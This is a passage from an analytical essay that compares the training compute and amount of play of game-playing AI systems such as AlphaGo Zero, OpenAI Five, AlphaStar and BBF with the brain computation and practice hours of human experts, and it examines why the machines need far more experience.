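The age at which chess players start also predicts their skill. Players who had started seriously by the age of 12 had about a one in four chance of reaching international level, against one in 55 for those who started later. Gobet and Campitelli found that starting age still predicted a player's rating after they allowed for the amount of practice. Burgoyne (2019) also found a modest advantage for players who started earlier, after controlling for experience (a standardised coefficient of −0.15). Children who start early may differ in other ways, or an hour of practice may teach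 a nine-year-old more than it teaches an adult, a difference that multiplying hours by a constant rate ignores.

The figures for Dota 2 are less certain. Brockman's guesses for the time needed to turn professional range from 12,000 to 20,000 hours, or 4.3 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Röhlcke and colleagues surveyed experienced amateurs who had played for about 1,840 hours, or 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Topson's ten hours a day in the year before his first world championship would alone total about 3,650 hours.

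A Go student who studied eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would reach 12,000 hours in five years. This schedule is only an illustration, but it suggests that 10,000 hours is a reasonable round number for becoming a strong expert, though not a world champion, in any of the three games.

### Four totals for the same player

The human total also depends on what counts as learning. The table shows four versions, all at 10^15 FLOP/s.

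| What counts | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours of practice | 3.6 × 10^7 s × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^22 | How much did the brain compute while the player practised? |
| The same hours, with a tenth of the brain engaged | 3.6 × 10^22 × 0.1 | 3.6 × 10^21 | How much of that computation served the game? |
| The player's whole life to age 20 | 6.3 × 10^8 s × 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | How much computation turns a newborn into an expert? |
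| That life, for 10,000 trainees per champion | 6.3 × 10^23 × 10^4 | 6.3 × 10^27 | How much do human brains compute for each champion they produce? |

The largest total is more than a million times the smallest, although the brain's rate is the same throughout.

Counting only practice time gives the closest match to a machine's training run, which also covers only the game. This excludes everything the player learned before the first lesson and any learning that continues during sleep.

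Nobody knows what share of the brain a game engages, so the tenth used in the table to scale down practice is a placeholder. Brain scans can't provide the figure, because they show where activity rises during a task, not what fraction of the brain's computation the task uses. The scans of chess players that Gobet and Campitelli review give conflicting results on which side of the brain is more active. Scaling down because most neurons are idle at any moment would also be wrong, since Carlsmith's estimate already uses average spike rates rather than maximum rates.

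OpenAI Five did not have to process images, so a fair comparison might leave out the computation human players use to see the screen. The visual cortex contains at most about 10% of the brain's neurons, so excluding it would lower the human total by at most about a tenth. Its share could be larger if measured by energy use or number of synapses, but the correction would still be small compared with the uncertainty in how much computation the brain performs per second.

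Counting the player's whole life makes sense when the machine starts from random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did, because people bring years of earlier learning to their first game. The cut-off age makes little difference to the total. Sergey Karjakin became a chess grandmaster at 12 years and seven months, by which time his brain would have performed about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the total for age 20. The drawback is that 10,000 hours is only about 6% of twenty years, and the rest includes sleep, school and much learning unrelated to the game.

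### Whether to count the people who fail

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes the case for the largest total. He argues that a single human lifetime is not enough to produce a Go champion, because almost everyone who tries to become one fails. A society therefore has to train many people to get one champion, and Branwen says there is no known way around this. By contrast, MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns without being given the rules, reaches champion level in Go, chess or shogi every time it is trained.

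He gives three counts of how many people it takes to produce a champion. The most conservative includes only the tens of thousands of children who have studied full-time at Go schools hoping to turn professional. The middle count is the roughly 100 million people who know how to play, and the highest is the total population of the countries that produce champions, about 1.4 billion. He puts the multiplier above 10,000 even on the most conservative count, which gives the 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the table. With 1.4 billion lives of twenty years, the total would be 8.8 × 10^32 FLOP. Human champions also decline after five or ten years at most, and the search for a replacement has to begin again, while a trained program keeps its strength without further training.

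One reply is that people learn much else in the meantime. Go professionals have other skills, and students who drop out of Go school keep everything else they learned in childhood. Branwen answers that these abilities count against human learning rather than in its favor, because nobody who wants a Go champion cares what else the champion can do. That is fair if the question is how much computation it takes to produce excellent Go, but less fair if it is how efficiently brains learn, since a brain that learns Go and many other things has learned more than a program that only plays Go. Counting only the trainees' practice would address much of this objection and reduce the conservative total to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

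Another reply is that if failed trainees count, failed designs should too. Researchers tried many networks and settings before arriving at MuZero. Branwen accepts the point but thinks it makes little difference. He estimates that such research typically takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final run, and sometimes less than the run itself, which is still far below a factor of 10,000. The search also has to be done only once, since anyone can then train another copy of the design, whereas each new generation of Go players has to go through the same selection.

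The more serious problem is that "champion" is a rank relative to other players. If ten times as many people took up Go, there would be ten times as many trainees for each champion, and this method would make human learning look ten times less efficient, even if people learned exactly as they do now. The multiplier is much smaller at levels that more people can reach. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, at least 34 of the 104 players had become chess masters, so the multiplier was about three. The sample came from clubs and tournaments and probably contained more strong players than usual, but even a multiplier of thirty would be far below 10,000.

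Human players improve by playing against one another, so a champion's opponents are part of the training. The totals for machines include opponents' computation, even that of AlphaStar's exploiter agents. A strict comparison would therefore also count the computation in human opponents' brains during the champion's practice games. With one opponent at a time, this would at most double the 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for practice.

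Branwen's total is a good measure of how much human computation goes into producing each world champion. For measuring how efficiently people learn, the computation in one player's practice hours and in that player's whole life are more useful figures. A comparison between a machine and the very best players should also allow for dropouts.

### Whether to count evolution

Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one could argue that the total should include the computation this took. Cotra's evolution anchor does include it, which raises her estimates to as much as about 10^50 FLOP, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read them.

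They think her lifetime anchor is the right one because evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information through the genome. The human genome holds billions of bits, many of them repetitive, and they consider this too little to contain the results of vastly more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime.

The size of the genome limits how much detailed knowledge a baby can inherit, but it does not show how much searching it took to find that genome. The combination of a safe may be only six digits long, yet a thief may have to try a million combinations to find it. Similarly, a few billion bits could hold a very good design for a learning system that took an immense amount of trial and error to discover.

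A better reason to leave evolution out is that the usual totals for AI systems exclude its closest equivalent, the work researchers do to design a network and choose its training method. Evolution also didn't shape the brain specifically for Go, so its computation would have to be divided among everything human brains can do. For consistency, anyone who included evolution would also need to count all the research behind the AI system, including the computation in the researchers' brains.

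## The ratios, and what they are made of

If evolution stays out of the count, a human expert's learning comes to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for 10,000 hours of practice, or 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a whole life up to the age of 20. Both totals assume that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days of parameter updates are 6.65 × 10^22 FLOP, so its compute ratio against practice alone is:

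6.65 × 10^22 ÷ (3.6 × 10^22) ≈ 1.8

Including the computation the system used to play its training games raises the ratio to about 2.5. Compared with a whole human life, the ratio with these games included is 0.14.

The denominator for DQN should be based on two hours of human practice instead of 10,000, because DeepMind compared DQN with a human games tester who had practised each Atari game for about two hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s, two hours come to 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

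*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) provides a second estimate for AlphaZero. It uses the totals behind OpenAI's chart and estimates that AlphaZero took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. This is close to the 3 × 10^22 FLOP scaled up from Epoch AI's entry.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to practice alone | Ratio to a whole life |
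|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Atari) | 2.3 × 10^15 | 0.0003 (two hours) | 4 × 10^-9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.61 × 10^23 | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI Five, updates only | 6.65 × 10^22 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI Five, with self-play | 8.9 × 10^22 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| AlphaStar | 6 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 to 3.1 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

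For the systems that mastered Go, Dota 2 or StarCraft II, the practice ratios run from about a third to four and a half, where 1 is the computation a human brain performs in 10,000 hours. Even the mistaken estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar would give a ratio of only 5.6. The whole-life ratios are all below one, because their denominator is 17.5 times larger. AlphaGo Zero therefore used more computation than a person by the practice ratio, but less by the whole-life ratio.

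Researchers have measured how many hours chess players practise, so AlphaZero can be compared with them. Its chess run took nine hours, compared with 34 for Go on the same number of chips, so it probably used about 10^22 FLOP. The average master in Gobet and Campitelli's sample had practised for 11,053 hours, equivalent to 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaZero therefore used roughly a quarter as much compute as the average master, and it finished far above master level.

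### How wrong the ratios could be

The brain's rate of computation is in the denominator of every ratio, and nobody has measured it. Carlsmith's main range for it runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which changes every ratio by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI Five's ratio of 2.5 becomes 250 at 10^13 and 0.025 at 10^17, so the same training run could have used 250 times as much computation as a person or a fortieth as much. AlphaGo Zero's ratio falls from 450 to 0.045 over the same range.

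Some published rates are higher still. Carey used a collection of estimates with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s, which would make OpenAI Five's ratio 0.0025. But that is roughly the computing rate needed to simulate every neuron with a detailed electrical model, rather than to match a person's play.

The other inputs matter less. Chess masters in Gobet and Campitelli's sample needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours, which is up to half an order of magnitude either side of 10,000. Training compute is typically uncertain by a factor of two or three, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty in orders of magnitude is:

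√(2² + 0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.1

Perfect records of every hour of practice and every chip operation would reduce this only from 2.1 to 2. For Dota 2, Brockman's guesses of 12,000 to 20,000 hours would put OpenAI Five's ratio between 1.2 and 2.1, a trivial change by comparison.

Comparisons between two machines are more secure, because the brain's rate cancels:

ratio 1 ÷ ratio 2 = (C1 ÷ C2) × (T2 ÷ T1)

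Whatever the brain's computing rate, the ratio for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run is about 12 times that for its three-day run, and DQN's ratio is at least a thousand times smaller than any other in the table. The order of AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar is much less certain, because their ratios differ by less than a factor of three and the estimates of their training compute could be off by about as much.

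DQN's low ratio is poor evidence that it learned efficiently. The formula assigns a person 10^15 FLOP/s for any game, however simple, while engineers can choose a network as small as the game allows. Simple games therefore tend to give low ratios.

AlphaGo Zero's ratio also depends on which published count is right. With Epoch AI's current entry of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, it would be 0.018 instead of 4.5. That entry probably covers only the updates to the network, and the hardware provides a way to check. According to *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), DeepMind trained the network on 64 GPU workers. OpenAI gives 5 to 10 teraflop/s as the speed of the GPUs in large projects between 2014 and 2016. At 33% utilisation, 40 days of training would come to:

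64 × (5 to 10 × 10^12) × 3.46 × 10^6 s × 0.33 ≈ 4 × 10^20 to 7 × 10^20 FLOP

Epoch AI's entry falls inside this range, so it can't include the thousands of chips used to play the games. This is a good reason to use the higher count here.

### One player or five

The table divides OpenAI Five's training compute by the figure for one human player, but its opponent, OG, was a team of five. Counting all five players raises the human total to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and lowers OpenAI Five's ratio from 2.5 to 0.5.

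A good argument for doing this is that the machine's total includes the operations of all five copies of its network, so the human total should also cover a team.

On the other hand, the five copies had identical parameters, so anything the network learned about one hero was immediately available to all of them, whereas each member of OG had to learn Dota 2 for himself. A single brain is therefore the better denominator for estimating how much computation it takes to learn the game once, and five brains for estimating how much it takes to produce a winning team. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the brain's rate of computation, but it is enough to determine whether OpenAI Five's ratio is above or below one.

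AlphaStar has the opposite problem, because its training produced three main players, one for each of the game's races. Dividing the training compute equally among them would lower its ratio to between 0.6 and 1.0. But the agents in the league learned by playing one another, so training a single race might well have taken more than a third of the total.

### More experience, less computation per second

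A ratio near one might suggest that the machine and the person learned in a similar way. Splitting the ratio in two shows how different they were. Let M be the number of seconds of play in a machine's training. Then:

C ÷ (B × T) = (M ÷ T) × (C ÷ M ÷ B)

The equation is true by definition, since M cancels. The first factor, M ÷ T, is the experience ratio, which is the machine's total playing time divided by the human's. The second is the machine's computation per second of play divided by the brain's rate of computation.

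For OpenAI Five, M should come from the 45,000 years of play that OpenAI reported, but that figure could count each game once or each of the five heroes separately. In June 2018 the system was playing 180 years of games a day, according to OpenAI (2018), or 900 years if each hero counts separately, as The Register pointed out. OpenAI gave an average of 250 years a day over the whole run. The run spanned ten months, but Berner and colleagues put the actual training time at 180 days because of restarts and reversals, and 180 days at 250 years a day makes 45,000 years.

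OpenAI's 45,000 years must be time on the game clock. Training took some seven million updates, each using one to three million new time steps of 0.133 seconds. All five heroes share each step, so the steps add up to between 30,000 and 90,000 years of game time. If the 45,000 years had counted each hero separately, the team would have played for only 9,000 years, far too few to supply the updates.

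The split for OpenAI Five is then:

- experience ratio: 45,000 years × 8,760 hours ÷ 10,000 hours ≈ 39,400
- computation per second of play: 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.42 × 10^12 s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s
- fraction of the brain's rate: 6.3 × 10^10 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 1/16,000
- compute ratio: 39,400 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 2.5

OpenAI Five had about 40,000 times as much experience as a human expert, but performed about 1/16,000 as much computation per second of experience, or about 1/21,000 counting only the updates. Their total computation is similar because these two differences happen to nearly cancel out.

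The rate is low because the network has only 159 million parameters, compared with the brain's 10^14 or more synapses. Playing and learning together take about eight FLOP per parameter per step, so five copies processing 7.5 steps a second would perform 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s, fairly close to the figure from dividing the totals. Counting all five members of OG would leave the experience ratio unchanged, because the machine's playing time would also be counted for five heroes, but the rate for each hero would fall to about 1/80,000 of a brain's.

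In Go the players set the pace, so converting games to years requires an assumption. Carey's was one hour a game. On that basis AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games amount to about 3,300 years, or 2,900 times a human expert's practice, and its computation per second of play is:

1.61 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (29 × 10^6 × 3,600 s) ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 1/650 of the brain's rate, and 2,900 ÷ 650 gives the ratio of 4.5 again. AlphaGo Zero had much less experience than OpenAI Five but did about 25 times as much computation per second of play. The difference per decision is even larger. At 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's training took about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, most of it for search, while OpenAI Five's took less than 2 × 10^9 for each action by one hero.

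DQN's playing time has to be estimated from its five million updates. If it made one update per decision and one decision every four frames, with the game running at 60 frames a second, it played for about 330,000 seconds, or 93 hours. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but it suggests that DQN had about 46 times the tester's practice. It performed about 7 × 10^9 FLOP per second of play, or 1/140,000 of the brain's rate.

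AlphaStar's experience is also uncertain. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that it played the equivalent of 200 human years in 44 days. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, said in an online discussion that it played about 10 million games, averaging ten minutes each. That is about 190 years of play. If the 200-year figure applies to each of the twelve learning agents rather than to the whole league, the total is 2,400 years. AlphaStar's experience ratio would then be twelve times the one in the table below and its computation per second one-twelfth, but the compute ratio would not change.

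| System | Time played | Experience ratio | FLOP per second of play | Fraction of brain's rate | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93 hours | 46 | 7 × 10^9 | 1/140,000 | 0.0003 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3,300 years | 2,900 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1/650 | 4.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 560 years | 490 | 7.4 × 10^11 | 1/1,360 | 0.36 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 2,400 years | 2,100 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 1/2,000 | 1.0 |
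| OpenAI Five, with self-play | 45,000 years | 39,400 | 6.3 × 10^10 | 1/16,000 | 2.5 |
| AlphaStar | 200 years | 175 | 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^13 | 1/105 to 1/57 | 1.7 to 3.1 |

At an hour a game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games and 24 million shogi games would add about 5,000 and 2,700 years. But the program played much faster. Silver and colleagues list its thinking time in Go as 200 milliseconds a move, so a game of 150 moves took about 30 seconds, and all 21 million games add up to only 20 years. At that pace, AlphaZero had 17.5 times a human expert's experience and ran at about 1/17 of the brain's rate, so the product of the two ratios is still 1.0. For Go and chess, it is safer to compare numbers of games than years. A person with 10,000 hours of experience could have played 10,000 one-hour games, or fewer if they spent some of that time studying. Dota 2 and StarCraft II do not have this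 problem, because those games run on a clock.

The experience ratio depends only on a system's playing time and an estimate of human practice, not on the brain's rate of computation. For OpenAI Five the ratio is about 40,000, and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of about five. OpenAI Five's rate of computation, as a fraction of the brain's, could be anything from 1/160 to 1/1,600,000. So there is strong evidence that these systems needed far more play than people do, but only weak evidence about how their total computation compares with a person's.

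No law makes the two differences cancel, and in DQN's case they fail to cancel by a factor of about 3,000. For the larger systems, budgets probably explain much of the agreement. Rahman and colleagues described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as using more than ten times the computation of any earlier model. By August 2018 OpenAI had committed most of its Dota project's computing power to a single model, so it could increase the total only by training for longer. These runs cost close to the most that a laboratory was willing to spend at the time. A game that required a thousand times the computation of human practice would have been too expensive to master, and so would be missing from the table.

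On a fixed budget, designers must also trade network size against the amount of play, since a network ten times larger gets about a tenth as much play for the same money. Engineers, unlike human players, could choose small networks and vast amounts of play because simulated games are cheap to run in parallel.

### Counting bits instead of operations

All the ratios so far measure people and machines in the same unit. In 2019 the engineer Eric Holloway used different ones and reached a very different answer. In Mind Matters' *The Brain Exceeds the Most Powerful Computers in Efficiency*, he estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training took 16 quintillion (1.6 × 10^19) processor cycles. He then supposed that a person concentrates on Go for an entire lifetime while consciously processing 50 bits of information a second, and treated each bit as one cycle. His total of 120 billion cycles corresponds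 to about 76 years:

50 × 2.4 × 10^9 s = 1.2 × 10^11

1.6 × 10^19 ÷ (1.2 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8

Holloway concluded that AlphaGo Zero would have to become about 100 million times more efficient to match a person. He saw this as a sign of "a stark quantitative line" between minds and machines.

His figure for the machine is about 10,000 times lower than OpenAI's count. Part of that gap may come from the difference in units, since a chip can perform many operations in one cycle. Using OpenAI's count would raise the apparent human advantage to about a trillion.

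The problem is the figure for the human. Fifty bits a second is an estimate of how much information passes through conscious thought, and it leaves out the work that neurons do to produce those thoughts. When a Go player glances at the board and sees that a group of stones is in danger, the brain has turned light on the retina into shapes and matched them against years of earlier games, almost entirely unconsciously. The count for AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, is meant to cover all the processing behind each move.

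Holloway acknowledges in a footnote that the brain has the potential for a petaflop per second, which is the 10^15 FLOP/s used here. Over the 76-year lifetime he assumes, that is 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If a cycle counts as one operation, his figure for AlphaGo Zero is about 150,000 times lower than the human's, instead of 130 million times higher. With OpenAI's count, the machine still uses about 15 times fewer operations than the human. Replacing his 50 per second with 10^15 changes the result by a factor of 20 trillion, more than any dispute about hours of practice or numbers of chips could.

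Bits would be a fair unit if both AlphaZero and the person were measured in them. AlphaZero chooses each Go move from 362 options, the 361 points on the board and a pass, so a move carries at most log2(362) ≈ 8.5 bits. At five moves a second, that is about 42 bits a second, slightly less than Holloway's figure for a person. Over all 21 million training games, the total is about 2.7 × 10^10 bits, less than a quarter of his total for a human lifetime.

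## Why machines need more experience than people

OpenAI Five played for about 40,000 times as long as a human expert practises. It began with random parameters, while a person starts a first game already able to see, tell objects apart and guess the goal. Several research groups have tested how much these abilities matter by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar games.

### What people bring to a new game

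In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues studied 127 people who each played one of four Atari games for the first time. The players had at least 15 minutes and knew only which keys to use. The researchers compared their scores with those of DDQN, an improved version of DQN, after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. In every game, people overtook DDQN's 115-hour score within a few minutes. In three of the four, they also reached the level of DeepMind's games tester. In Frostbite and Venture they beat even the 920-hour score, though the researchers had picked those two games because people were known to do well at them.

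They then changed the conditions in Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One group played with the birds, fish and crabs blurred into anonymous shapes and averaged 417 points in their first episode, against 356 for ordinary players, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another group read the instruction manual first and averaged 1,848. A third watched a short video of a competent player and averaged 1,144, a score that normally took about five minutes of play to reach. People who watched the video might have copied what they saw, but the manual gave readers no moves to copy. It seems more likely that the manual and the video both helped players work out how the game behaved, so that they could plan.

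*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) removed people's prior knowledge more thoroughly. The researchers built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, then changed its appearance or controls but kept the underlying layout. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

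| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Whole screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
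| As in the textured version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 |

People benefited from knowing what keys and spikes are, but they benefited more from knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating. When objects appeared as plain blocks, players could still walk up to each block and see what happened. Once decoys covered the platforms, players no longer knew where to start. This helps reconcile these results with those from Frostbite, where blurring had no detectable effect. The blurred birds and fish still stood out as objects, and the water, ice and igloos remained recognisable. Knowing about real birds is also of little use in Frostbite, because its birds can push a person along.

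Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, because the altered games might simply have been harder to make out. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising the empty space made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the agent's network, which applied the same filters across the whole screen. This builds in an assumption that things that look alike are alike, so the network's structure gives it a starting point even when its parameters are random.

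The smaller game also gives a direct comparison of experience. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the familiar pictures. The agent needed about 4 million either way:

4,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1,300

4,000,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 600

Unfamiliar textures therefore only halved the gap. Removing every visual cue about objects would presumably have narrowed it further. Doing so slowed people elevenfold in the larger game, and the same slowdown here would leave the agent needing about 120 times as many actions as a person. That figure is a guess, since it applies a result from one game to another. The true slowdown was probably more than elevenfold, because many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers stopped everyone at 30 minutes. Even without the visual cues, people still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that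 games have goals. Prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap, but these experiments can't show whether it explains all of it.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

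### Newer machines, newer games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with reinforcement learning agents and with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The human data came from 32 adults who played six games inside a brain scanner, with nine levels per game and a minute per level. Everything on the screen was a coloured square, so players had to find out by experiment which square they controlled and which ones would kill them. The reasoning models received the same information as text.

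People took a median of 73 steps to win a level for the first time. DDQN took 4,657, or 64 times as many, even after Botos and colleagues had tried 256 combinations of settings for each game. The count excludes the steps spent on those trials. They put the usual gap between people and reinforcement learning agents at a factor of 10 to 100. Another agent, EfficientZero V2, took a median of 173 steps, but that figure seems to leave out its earlier training on easier warm-up levels. When the researchers included that training, its learning times were slightly further from people's than DDQN's were.

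The reasoning models needed about as many steps as people did. DeepSeek V4-Pro had a median of 65 steps, and the medians for all eight models ranged from 61 to 121. These figures cover only the levels that a player won, which makes weak players look better than they are. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, had the lowest median but won only 12 of 108 levels. People won 75% of theirs. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, won 65% by the main count, although a supplementary table gives 87%. The models had also received general hints about how such games work. Even so, they learned from far less play than agents that started from scratch.

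In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) used an easier target for machines, the average score of 20 people who played each of eight simple games for 100 seconds after being told only the controls. They measured how many steps reinforcement learning agents took to match that score. An agent took 1 million steps in a copy of Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps, and 81 million in a copy of CoinRun, a platform game. In two of the eight games, neither of the two training methods they tried reached the average human score.

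Each step was one frame. If the games ran at 60 frames a second, as browser games usually do, a person saw about 6,000 frames in 100 seconds. The agents therefore needed about 170 times as much play in one game and 13,500 times as much in the other. Truong and colleagues used the same settings for every game, so tuning might reduce both figures. The ratio varies so much between games that it would be misleading to quote a single number for how much more experience machines need.

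A reasoning model might do well at a new game because it has read about similar ones. To make this less likely, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Each player had five attempts per game, except on the hardest, where they had ten.

The best human player reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the model averaged 61.0 over all attempts, and the player averaged 53.5. They improved by similar amounts from the first few attempts to the last few, the model by 23.0 points and the player by 21.6. Li and colleagues selected the best players by their peak scores, and the top five averaged 75.1, so a typical player would presumably do worse. On these games at least, the best models seem to learn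 about as much from a handful of attempts as skilled people do.

None of the models' parameters changed during play. The models instead learned from a written record of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points over its attempts when Li and colleagues gave it the full record, and by 0.3 points when they erased the record between attempts.

Other evidence is less favourable to the models. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) examined how players' choices, not only their scores, changed over repeated games. Beginners at Othello, for example, tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, and learn later that this can leave them with few good moves. People moved fairly steadily from such short-sighted choices towards better ones, while language-model agents designed to learn from their own experience improved erratically and often lost their gains.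 One possible reason for the difference is that a model can write down a hidden rule in a sentence, while good judgement about an Othello position is harder to put into words.

Prior knowledge from text and pictures also seems to help less in fast, visual games. *AtariBench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text on Atari games, played for 30 seconds at a time. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the individual games came first in 14 of the 16 games. Because those agents had practised and the models had not, the results don't measure learning speed, but they do show that general knowledge was not enough to replace practice.

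### Trading computation for experience

A learner that starts from nothing can still make do with less play if it computes more about each moment. The standard test of this is Atari 100k, which allows a system 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, as *NASDAQ* (2026) explains, so the limit comes to 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Researchers put the scores on a common scale, where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1:

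normalised score = (system − random) ÷ (human − random)

The human player is usually DeepMind's tester, who also practised for two hours, so a system that scores 1 has an experience ratio of about 1.

EfficientZero was the first system to pass this mark on average. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean score of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, and the system beat the human on 14 of the 26 games. A later version of DQN had already achieved similar scores, with a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959, but it needed 500 times as much play. It trained on 200 million frames, which *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) converts to 38.5 days. The same paper notes that some Atari systems had trained on 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play.

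EfficientZero saves experience by planning. AlphaGo Zero could search ahead because its programmers had given it the rules of Go, but EfficientZero first has to learn an approximation of the rules. One part of its network turns the screen into a compact internal description. Another predicts how a given action will change that description and what reward will follow. Tree search then explores these predictions. Simulating a move takes computation but uses none of the two hours of play. When the predictions are wrong, the search can favor bad moves, especially early in training.

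Another way to reduce the experience a system needs is to train it repeatedly on the same moments of play. The later DQN made one update from its store of past play for every four decisions, a replay ratio of 0.25. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports that BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a system from 2023, works best at a ratio of 8. BBF also has a much larger network, with about 39 million parameters. A large network trained repeatedly on the same two hours of play tends to memorise them instead of learning general patterns. To prevent this, BBF periodically resets its network in part and keeps its parameter values small. It also learns to predict its own internal description of future frames, which gives it more to learn from each frame than the score alone.

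The cost of this can be estimated roughly by comparing BBF with DQN:

- DQN: 50 million decisions × 0.25 = 12.5 million updates
- BBF: 100,000 decisions × 8 = 800,000 updates

BBF had a five-hundredth of DQN's experience but made about a sixteenth as many updates, or 32 times as many per decision. Each update also took more computation. The small DQN network from the earlier calculation has about 0.7 million parameters, and BBF's has nearly 60 times as many. If the computation per update grows in proportion to the number of parameters, BBF did about 1,900 times as much computation per decision and nearly four times as much in total. These figures are rough, because the later DQN had a somewhat larger network than the one used here and image-processing layers take more computation than their parameter count suggests. They suggest that cutting the experience by a factor of 500 did not reduce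 the total computation.

Scaling up DQN's compute per update in the same way gives an estimate of about 2 × 10^16 FLOP for BBF. The compute ratio is then about 0.003 relative to two hours of human practice. BBF's true figure could easily be ten or twenty times higher, partly because it makes extra predictions, but the ratio would still be well below 1. As with DQN, the low ratio mostly reflects how simple Atari games are.

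Two hours of practice also doesn't measure how quickly people learn. In most of the games that Tsividis and colleagues studied, ordinary players reached the tester's standard in less than 15 minutes. Compared with those players, a system that needs two hours has an experience ratio of at least 8.

Progress since EfficientZero depends on which average one uses. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives BBF a mean of 2.247, higher than EfficientZero's, but a median of 0.917, which is lower, and puts BBF above the human tester on only 12 games. The paper's new method beats the tester on more games than BBF. Because a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, raise the means, many researchers prefer the average of the middle half of the scores. BBF's is 1.045, about level with the tester.

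More computation doesn't always help. Feigenbaum and colleagues tried two ways of making BBF about five times larger, keeping the replay ratio at 2 throughout to save money.

| Version | Parameters | Average of middle half of scores | Training cost, in GPU-hours (BBF = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Five BBF networks, averaged | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |
| One wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |

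The ensemble of five networks needs more than five times the compute because each network learns from the average of all five predictions, which takes 25 evaluations where BBF needs one. It used eight times the compute and raised the score by 14%. The single wide network used even more compute and did worse than the original, probably because it memorised its limited experience. Raising the replay ratio looks like a more efficient use of compute. BBF's listed score of 1.045 presumably comes from its best ratio of 8, so four times as many updates seem to have raised the score more than the ensemble did with eight times the compute.

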